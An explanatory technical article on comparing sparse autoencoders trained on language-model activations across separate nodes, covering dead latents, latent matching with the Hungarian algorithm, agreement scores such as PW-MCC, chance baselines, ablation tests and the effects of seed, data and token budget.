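# Comparing sparse autoencoders trained on different nodes: dead latents, feature agreement and consensus checks

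## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what nodes could compare

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that people can read. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Training produces a long list of directions called a dictionary, and many of these directions have a plain meaning, such as Arabic script or adverbs of frequency. Two SAEs rarely learn the same dictionary, even when they are trained on the same network. Comparing them requires deciding what counts as the same entry and how to handle unused entries, which still take up space in the dictionary.

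### Activations, neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer model whose activations held 512 numbers, one per neuron. One of these neurons responded to several unrelated kinds of text: Korean, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

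Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a concept or direction that the model is thought to represent. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles but for many more at nearly right angles, and features along these directions interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once. Different languages seldom appear in the same passage, so they can share neurons. In the Bricken experiment, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

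Superposition remains a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can appear without it, and that SAEs can find readable directions without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model isn't using superposition.

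### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers f, most of them zero, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero. Each position in f is a latent. A latent has one row of E, its encoder vector, which detects a direction in the activation, and one column of D, its decoder vector, which adds a direction to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

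The word "latent" distinguishes a unit inside the SAE from a feature of the model, which papers often conflate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that authors use "feature" for several different ideas, which is why many now call the unit a "latent". A latent may capture a feature of the model, only part of one, or an accident of the training run.

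Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents switch on, and λ sets its weight. Some recipes drop the penalty and use σ to limit how many latents can be active.

A toy example shows how the two terms conflict. Let the activation be x = (2, 4), and give the SAE three latents with the directions "across" (1, 0), "up" (0, 1) and "slant" (0.6, 0.8). Let each encoder vector equal its decoder vector, and set the offsets to zero. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2 for across, 4 for up, and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for slant. Decoding all three values would give (4.64, 7.52), which is far too large. Keeping only the largest value gives f = (0, 0, 4.4) and x̂ = 4.4 × (0.6,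 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), with a squared error of 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64.

The across and up latents together would have reconstructed the activation exactly, but both would have to be active. If S(f) counts active latents, the slanted reconstruction has a loss of 0.64 + λ and the exact one has a loss of 2λ, so the slanted one has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.64. The activation alone doesn't determine which reconstruction is right. Real dictionaries have thousands of directions, which leaves far more room for this ambiguity.

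Four ways of enforcing sparsity are in common use.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds λ times the sum of the latents' values to the loss. The penalty also pushes down the latents that ought to be on, so reconstructions come out too small.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no sparsity penalty.
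- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others; after training, a fixed threshold takes over from the comparison within the batch.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it untouched. The penalty is a plain count of active latents, known as L0.

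The toy SAE also shows why a threshold helps. On a second activation, (4, 0), across gets 4 and rebuilds it perfectly, but slant also gets 2.4. A ReLU latent can output zero there only if its offset drops to −2.4, and then it gives 2.0 instead of 4.4 on the activation (2, 4). A JumpReLU threshold of 3 blocks the 2.4 and keeps the full 4.4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make this argument for JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity.

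The standard summary of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE captures. Gao and colleagues divide the SAE's squared error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio. The two toy activations have an average of (3, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, so the baseline error is 10. When the SAE keeps only the largest value per activation, its error is 0.64 + 0, so explained variance is 93.6%.

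A dead latent is one that fires on no input in a stated window of data (Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens); the others are live. In the toy, up is dead over the two activations because it loses to slant on one and to across on the other. Adding (0, 3) to the window makes it live. Even while up is dead, its decoder vector remains in the dictionary, so a program that compares dictionaries will compare it too.

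### Three situations in which nodes compare

A node here, as in distributed computing, is a machine, or a party with its own machines, that trains or runs a model and can report results to others. Nodes that each train an SAE can exchange explained variance, the dictionaries themselves, or a record of which latents fire on an agreed text. Dictionaries can't be compared entry by entry, because latents have no particular order, and shuffling them rearranges the weights without changing the function the SAE computes. A comparison therefore starts with matching, which pairs each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other, and ends with an agreement score, a single number that measures how alike the two dictionaries are. The interpretation of a score depends on how the nodes differ.

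*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had to do with characters inside longer words. Paulo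 and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training from different starting weights ends in different ones.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early, but the dictionaries still differed substantially. With BatchTopK, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, by the same strict definition. ReLU SAEs shared more, at 28%, 41% and 47%. These figures probably overstate the agreement between nodes that train independently, because two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same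 seed.

The kind of training data matters as well as the amount. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained only on general web-style text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. Two honest nodes that trained on different text could therefore disagree about whether a model has an internal direction for refusal.

**Different models.** When nodes train SAEs on different models, the vectors can't be compared, because position 17 in one model's activation doesn't correspond to position 17 in another's. Nodes can still compare when their latents fire. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models on the same dataset from different seeds and fitted an SAE to each. In the second SAE, they found a latent whose firing had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first SAE's Arabic-script latent, over about 41 million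 tokens. They say they chose the latents in this part of the study because they were easy to analyse, so the result shows that a latent can recur across models but gives little evidence of how many do.

Explained variance is a single number that nodes can easily send and compare, but these results show that nodes can match on it and still have largely different dictionaries.

### What a consensus check would add

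A consensus check is a procedure in which nodes compare reports and flag or reject those that differ too much. Suppose a developer, a regulator's laboratory and a university group each have access to the same model. The developer publishes a dictionary and says what its latents mean. If the other two train their own SAEs and compare, each party's account of the model's internals gets a test that does not rest on trusting the party that wrote it. (How much difference is too much, and how many dishonest nodes the scheme could survive, are harder matters.)

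Comparing runs is most appealing when outsiders cannot see the training data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider SAEs trained on private text, whose owners share the dictionary and its explanations but not the text. Readers therefore cannot check the explanations against the text, but a latent that recurs across runs is more likely to reflect something in the data than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues discuss repeated runs, which the owner could do alone. Spreading the runs across parties that do not trust each other extends their argument.

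Nodes in decentralised AI systems already check each other's computation. In *HadAgent* (2026), a design for serving AI agents over a blockchain, a node runs a model with fixed weights, input and decoding settings, and a master node repeats the run to see whether the output matches. At intervals, the master nodes re-run a random sample of tasks and vote on the results. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained across untrusted machines, relies on validators who audit a node's commitments up to 100 times faster than the node produced its answers. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a client compares internal representations on a few samples to detect whether a server has swapped in a substantially different model.

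All three can be checked because the same weights and the same input should give the same numbers. SAE training has no such reference result. Two honest nodes that follow the same recipe from different seeds may share less than half their latents, so a naive check would flag them both. If the nodes agreed on the seed, the data and the code in advance, their dictionaries should come out nearly identical, but the check would then again be recomputation. It would show that everyone ran the agreed program, and the parties would have one account of the model between them instead of three.

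Agreement between SAEs has so far been a research measure, and nobody appears to have published or deployed a system that uses it to accept or reject a node's report. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses it to judge a training method, and Barez and colleagues want researchers to report it alongside reconstruction loss. Song and colleagues argue that low agreement is largely due to training choices, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That score isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Song and colleagues average the similarity of matched decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose count the latents that pass a threshold on both encoder and decoder. A pair of dictionaries could score well on the average and poorly on the count, so whether a node passes could depend on which measure is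 used.

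## Matching latents across nodes and scoring their agreement

Scores of 0.80 and 42% differ partly because they are calculated in different ways from a table of similarities between latents. The difference is easiest to see on a table small enough to work through by hand.

### Why latents need matching

The order of latents is arbitrary, so a program that compared the toy SAE entry by entry with a copy in which "up" comes first would compare "across" with "up" and return a cosine similarity of 0. Paulo and Belrose therefore require a sound method to conclude that an SAE and a shuffled copy of it contain the same latents. Three latents have only six orders, but 16,384 latents have far too many to try one by one, so the method has to search for a good pairing.

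The length of a decoder vector is also arbitrary, because in a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder vector and offset while halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most training recipes fix the length at 1, and cosine similarity ignores length anyway.

The comparison begins with a table that has one row for each latent of node A, one column for each latent of node B, and a cosine similarity in each cell. Most researchers compute these similarities from the decoder vectors. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose decoder vectors over activations because they take less computation to compare and capture what a latent adds to the reconstruction.

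### Best-match and one-to-one pairing

Suppose the two nodes have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Best-match pairing takes the largest number in each row. A1 and A2 both go to B1, and A3 goes to B3. Two latents can have the same match, and B2 ends up with none.

One-to-one pairing uses every latent exactly once and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. The standard tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which minimizes a total, so it runs on a matrix of dissimilarities. Subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row doesn't change which pairing has the lowest total, because every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from that row. The same is true of columns. The algorithm keeps subtracting from rows and columns until it can build a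 complete pairing from zeros.

1. Turn each cosine into a cost of 1 minus the cosine. The rows become A1 (0.05, 0.40, 0.80), A2 (0.10, 0.50, 0.90) and A3 (0.85, 0.70, 0.60).
2. Subtract each row's smallest cost from that row: A1 (0, 0.35, 0.75), A2 (0, 0.40, 0.80), A3 (0.25, 0.10, 0).
3. Do the same for columns. Only B2 lacks a zero, and its smallest cost is 0.10: A1 (0, 0.25, 0.75), A2 (0, 0.30, 0.80), A3 (0.25, 0, 0).
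4. A1 and A2 both have their only zero under B1, so no complete pairing exists yet. Column B1 and row A3 together cover all the zeros, and the smallest cost outside them is 0.25. Subtract 0.25 from rows A1 and A2 and add it back to column B1: A1 (0, 0, 0.50), A2 (0, 0.05, 0.55), A3 (0.50, 0, 0).
5. Now A2 can take B1, A1 can take B2 and A3 can take B3, all at zero.

The total similarity is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.90, compared with 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.85 if A1 were paired with B1. The algorithm has broken up the closest pair in the table to gain 0.05 overall, so A1 is matched at 0.60 even though its similarity to B1 is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.7, best-match pairing finds a counterpart for two of node A's three latents, while one-to-one pairing finds one.

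On trained dictionaries, the two matching methods usually agree more closely than they do in this table. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used best-match pairing for their main results and repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the fraction of shared latents hardly changed when they switched methods, because the Hungarian algorithm had paired most latents with their nearest neighbours.

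The choice matters more when a dictionary has more latents than there are features to learn. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the conference version of their position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known features. The SAEs recovered the features well, with a mean similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this to several latents being able to represent the same feature, so that different runs settle on different ones. The scoring method also contributes, because comparing an SAE with the known features uses only its 80 best-matching latents, while comparing two SAEs one-to-one uses all 160 from each.

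The practical reason to use best-match pairing is that it needs less time and memory than the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to run the Hungarian algorithm on 65,536 latents. At that size, the similarity table has 4.3 billion cells and takes up 17 gigabytes at four bytes per cell. Best-match pairing can process the table in blocks and discard each block after use. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) make a sensible compromise by tracking best matches during training and running the Hungarian algorithm once at the end.

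### Turning a matching into a score

The simplest agreement score is the mean best cosine, which papers often call mean max cosine similarity:

M(A→B) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder vectors and n is the number of latents in A. For the table above, the score is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40)/3 = 0.75. Starting from node B instead gives (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40)/3 = 0.65, so two nodes can run the same formula on the same files and get different scores. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* averages the two directions to avoid this.

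Song and colleagues instead average over a one-to-one matching. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max over matchings Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and the maximum over all one-to-one matchings. Searching over matchings takes care of order, dividing by the lengths takes care of scale, and the absolute value treats a vector and its opposite as the same. For the 3-by-3 table PW-MCC is 1.90/3 = 0.63. Brzozowski and Chung report one minus the average matched cosine, without the absolute value, and call it a distance. The absolute value is a questionable choice for SAEs. Most SAE latents can't take negative values, so a latent that adds a direction and a latent that adds its opposite push the reconstruction opposite ways, and PW-MCC would still count them as a perfect pair.

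The name PW-MCC is also misleading, because the score does not measure correlation between activations. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses "MCC" for the mean correlation between the activations of matched latents, and reports the similarity of their decoder vectors separately. Two nodes that each report "MCC = 0.8" may therefore have measured different things.

Any average also loses the shape of the distribution. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.20. Paulo and Belrose found something closer to the second pattern, with one cluster of close pairs and another of nearly unrelated ones, which is the reason to count pairs above a threshold.

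The conventional cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which Gerasimov and colleagues took from Leask and colleagues, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. They found that raising it reduced the number of latents counted as reproducible for every type of SAE but did not change how the types ranked. Because the number depends on the threshold, a percentage of reproducible latents means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

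With more than two SAEs, nodes can also score each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues define its reappearance probability by training N + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed, picking one as the anchor, and counting:

p̂ᵢ = (number of the other N SAEs containing a latent with cosine ≥ 0.7 to latent i) / N

They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment had 96 SAEs, so a stable latent had to reappear in at least 91 of the other 95. Three nodes give only two comparisons per latent, which is too few to estimate p̂ this precisely. A latent whose true probability is 0.8 will match in both comparisons 64% of the time, giving p̂ = 1. The estimate also doesn't measure what a latent does, because the formula uses only decoder vectors.

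### Close vectors and the same partner

The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor. In the worked example, it pairs A3 with B3 at a cosine similarity of 0.40. Being paired is therefore not evidence that two latents are similar. Even if their decoder vectors are close, their encoder vectors may not correspond.

Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent guards against both problems by requiring the Hungarian algorithm to produce the same match when run separately on the encoder vectors and on the decoder vectors. This can greatly reduce the share of latents that count as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* includes SAEs with 1,568 latents trained on images of handwritten digits from three seeds. For one common recipe, 48% of latents had a decoder vector within 0.7 of one in another run, but only 1.7%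 met the strict definition, and a node could honestly report either figure.

The encoder needs a separate check because it is often less accurate than the decoder. Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on artificial activations built from 6,144 known directions. Its decoder vectors matched the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, but its activations had a mean correlation of only 0.78 with the true ones. When they kept the decoder fixed and solved for the best activations on each input, the correlation rose to 0.96, so most of the error came from the encoder.

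In an extreme case, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied trained SAEs and reassigned each latent's encoder vector and offset to a different latent, leaving the decoder vectors unchanged. Each latent in the copies therefore detects one feature and writes another. Every decoder vector still has a cosine of 1 with its original, so the broken copies would get perfect scores on mean best cosine, PW-MCC and reappearance probability.

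### How much agreement chance produces

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a cosine that scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. A best match is the largest of n such cosines, and the largest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations out. So the chance level for a best match is about

√(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, this gives √(19.4/768), or 0.16. The approximation is slightly high, and a fuller calculation gives about 0.14. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the level from the statistics of random unit vectors and matches measured baselines to within 0.03% for widths from 128 to 1,024.

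The same agreement score can mean different things at different activation widths. Liu's SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer levelled off at a mean best cosine of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. Well-trained SAEs on a 1,024-dimensional layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These multiples don't compare cleanly across widths either, because perfect agreement in the small transformer would have been only about 3.3 times chance. Reporting the raw score and the chance level side by side is safer.

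An agreement score reported without its chance level can hide a total lack of agreement. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited computing power in which reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity of the decoder vectors was within 1.5% of the level expected from random dictionaries.

Real dictionaries contain clusters of similar directions, though, which might produce matches that the random-vector formula doesn't predict. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for this by multiplying one SAE's decoder by a random rotation. This preserves every angle inside the dictionary, and so its clusters, but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached a cosine of 0.7. Without the rotation, the mean best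 cosine between their SAEs on Pythia-70M was 0.79, while the formula gives a chance level of about 0.19.

Lim and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.7 with one set for each sparsity level, at the 95th percentile of similarities from random comparisons. This raised the matched share for SAEs with 256 active latents per token from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. That was still lower than the share for SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents, which was at least 65.7% under the same rule.

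A rotation control can miss false agreement that comes from a layer's average activation. If the activations lie far from the origin, vectors that stay near the data share a large component pointing toward that average. Brzozowski and Chung clustered the activations of one Pythia-160M layer and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. Rotating one dictionary would turn its shared component away from the other's, so the control score would be near zero and the inflated score would look genuine. Nodes should subtract the average before training. They can also shuffle the finished matches between latents, which leaves any shared component in place.

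SAEs can also agree because they started from the same decoder, which can't be detected from a score computed at the end of training. Brzozowski and Chung identify this problem in the experiments that gave archetypal SAEs, a variant whose decoder vectors must stay close to the data, a reputation for agreeing across runs. Every run in those experiments began from the same decoder, so the distance between dictionaries was zero before training started. When the runs started from different decoders, the distance between archetypal SAEs was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens of training, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Shared starting points are easy to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed.

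### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Similar vectors are only indirect evidence that two latents match, so nodes can also check whether matched latents fire together. Both nodes run the model and their SAEs on the same text, record each latent's activation on every token, and compute the correlation for each matched pair. Lim and colleagues did this on 1.31 million held-out tokens for latents that had matches in both other runs. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, for the latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and for a random latent that fired equally often.

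That is good evidence that a cosine above 0.7 usually finds the right counterpart. But it covers only latents that cleared the threshold, so it can't show how many true counterparts the threshold misses. All the runs also used the same data order, which Lim and colleagues think made their dictionaries easier to match.

Two latents that fire together could still affect the model differently, which is what Li set out to measure in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These networks turn an image into a set of vectors, mostly one per patch. For each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and matched 128 latents from each to the other four, which made 2,560 pairs. The test removes one latent's contribution from every token, runs the remaining layers and records the change δ in the encoder's output. It repeats this with the matched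 latent to get δ′, and compares the two over 500 held-out images:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. Loosening the bound to 0.5 raised those figures only to 16% and 75%. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among latents, or when the comparison was against SAEs whose decoder vectors had stayed random. All 640 pairs from the copies with reassigned encoders also failed.

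No pair in these settings passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. Plenty of pairs that cleared 0.7 failed anyway: 208 of 512 in the worst setting and 226 of 2,016 in the best. Li's formula for the mismatch at the SAE's own layer, before any later layers run, shows why:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and r is the size of the matched latent's activations relative to the original's. If c is 0.7 and the activations are exactly proportional, so that ρ is 1, the best possible r is 0.7 and the error is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, about twice the bound of 0.25. With c and ρ both at 0.9, the error is still at least 0.34. To get below the bound, the product of c and ρ has to be about 0.87 or more. When Li fitted thresholds to predict the outcome of the full test from cosines alone, the decoder threshold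 was 0.96. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable sign that two latents are related, but it doesn't reliably show that they are interchangeable.

The layer error can also substitute for the full test, and it needs no computation beyond the SAE's layer. It misclassified between 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosines. However, one pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on images that weren't used to select the pair. Li also tried replacing a latent with a combination of several from the other SAE, but few additional pairs passed. The pass rates come from small SAEs trained on 4,000 images and may not hold for language models, but the formula is derived algebraically and applies to any SAE with decoder vectors of length 1.

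Tests of this kind can also be used to compare matching methods. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 journal submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares cosine matching with optimal-transport matching. It evaluates the matches by ablation, as Li does, and by substitution, which puts the matched latent in the original's place. Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to move one cloud of points onto another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies it between layers of one model. It represents each latent as the cloud of 500 activations on which the latent fires most strongly, and compares that cloud with those of the 25 candidates whose centres are nearest. Because this method depends on what latents respond to, it is a useful additional check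 on decoder cosines, but it requires running the model on a large shared text.

### What nodes should report

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends publishing reconstruction, decoder matching against a chance level, activation agreement on held-out text, and some downstream check together. For nodes, a workable version of that advice would be:

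- Explained variance, the average number of active latents per token, the model's width, the dictionary size, and the number of live latents with the window used to count them.
- The fraction of shared latents under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule, next to the looser fraction that uses decoder vectors only. A large gap between them points to the encoders.
- The mean matched decoder cosine, with its formula written out and the same score for a randomly rotated dictionary beside it.
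- The median activation correlation of matched pairs on a text that all nodes agree on and none trained on, with the same figure for shuffled pairs.
- The share of a random sample of latents whose layer error is at most 0.25, and an ablation test on a smaller sample if the nodes can afford it.
- The decoder cosine before training began, and whether the nodes shared a seed, a data order or a starting dictionary.

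Song and colleagues advise averaging over all pairs of runs. With four nodes, each node appears in three of the six pairs, so one badly trained SAE lowers half the scores. Nodes should publish the full table of pairwise scores along with the average.

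## Choosing the training setup on each node

Pairwise scores depend heavily on how the nodes trained their SAEs. A larger token budget alone can raise the fraction of shared latents more than tenfold, so a low score is hard to interpret unless the nodes agreed on a common setup first. Some of the setup should still differ between nodes, though, or the comparison becomes recomputation.

### Seed

The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured on Pythia 160M came from one pair of SAEs, which left open whether the other 58% of latents would turn up in a third run. They trained seven more SAEs on the same data in the same order, for nine in total, and ran the Hungarian algorithm on all 36 pairs. For every group of two to nine SAEs, they counted the latents in each member that had no counterpart in any of the others. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

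That is far more than the roughly 1% (0.58⁸) that would remain unmatched after eight comparisons if every latent had the same 42% chance of finding a match in each new SAE. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others. Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of unmatched latents as the number of SAEs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that keeps falling, which suggests that some latents would never find a match however many SAEs were compared. A fourth or fifth node would help distinguish the reproducible latents from the rest, but it wouldn't raise the overlap between any two nodes.

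Over 10 million tokens, the latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often tended to have none. Firing frequency isn't reliable enough to use as a filter, though, because a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the average fully matched latent.

Paulo and Belrose first released these results in a January 2025 preprint. The main figures, including the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, are the same in the ICLR 2026 version.

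The rule that sets the starting weights from the seed also affects how well runs agree. In the handwritten-digit experiments of *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, only 3.6% of latents had a close decoder match in another run when the encoder and decoder started from unrelated random values. Starting the decoder as a copy of the encoder and holding decoder vectors at length 1 raised that figure to the 48% mentioned earlier. Nodes should use the same starting rule with different seeds, since runs that share a seed can agree just because they started from the same weights.

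### Data and data order

The order in which the SAE sees its batches of activations is a second source of randomness in training. Brzozowski and Chung sorted earlier stability studies by which source each one varied. Paulo and Belrose, and Song and colleagues, changed the starting weights and kept the batch order fixed. The archetypal SAE paper kept the starting weights fixed and changed the batch order. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose experiments supply much of the evidence below, varied only the starting weights and gave all their SAEs the same sampling order.

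Most published overlap figures therefore compare runs that differ only in the seed. Separate organisations would usually also train on different text in a different order, so they should expect lower overlap than these studies report, though how much lower is hard to say. A test by Brzozowski and Chung offers a hint. They gave two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M the same starting dictionary, and the other random choices in training still pushed them apart. After training, the average matched cosine distance between them was 0.112, where 0 would mean identical dictionaries.

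Each node can measure the effect of the seed by training two SAEs on its own data with different seeds and checking how much their features overlap. If the overlap between nodes is lower than this, the further drop comes from the data or from some other difference in setup. The extra run takes little compute at small scale. In *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), a run of 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

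The choice of text collection seems to matter less if both nodes use the same one. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with two broad text collections, the Pile and Dolma, using five seeds for each. Pairs of SAEs trained on the Pile agreed about as well as pairs trained on Dolma.

Two nodes can read the same text and still train on different data if they keep different activations. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a small training set from a long stream of activations. Random sampling preserved the distribution of activation lengths. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, favoured unusually long vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, the activations in its 5-million-token selection were on average 28.8% longer than those in the full stream.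 SAEs trained on such selections generally reconstructed activations less well, though in 79% of matched comparisons a language model could describe their latents more accurately. Nodes should also agree on smaller filters. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, drop the marker that begins each text and any activation more than ten times the reference length.

### Token budget

The Ghosh experiments show most clearly that SAEs reconstruct activations well long before their features agree. They scored reconstruction by how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activation, with 1 meaning all of it. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the score at 5 million tokens was only 0.007 below that of the 500-million-token reference, and at 25 and 50 million tokens the gap was 0.002. Over the same range, the strictly shared fraction rose from 2% to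 29%, so a node could not have told from its reconstruction score that its dictionary was still changing.

The same happened on other models. With BatchTopK, the shared fraction rose from 1% at 5 million tokens to 18% at 50 million on Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model, and from 2% to 15% on Pythia-160M. ReLU SAEs started higher and gained less, rising from 19% to 30% on Qwen and from 24% to 32% on Pythia. These figures compare a small run with a large one, and the runs may have shared a seed, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the overlap between SAEs trained independently on two nodes.

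Most undertrained latents can be matched to a counterpart before they are accurate. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but the average matched decoder cosine was only 0.45. By 50 million tokens, the two matchings agreed on 83%. A short training run is therefore likely to produce many pairs that both matchings agree on but that miss the 0.7 threshold. This is a different problem from learning unrelated latents, and training longer fixes it.

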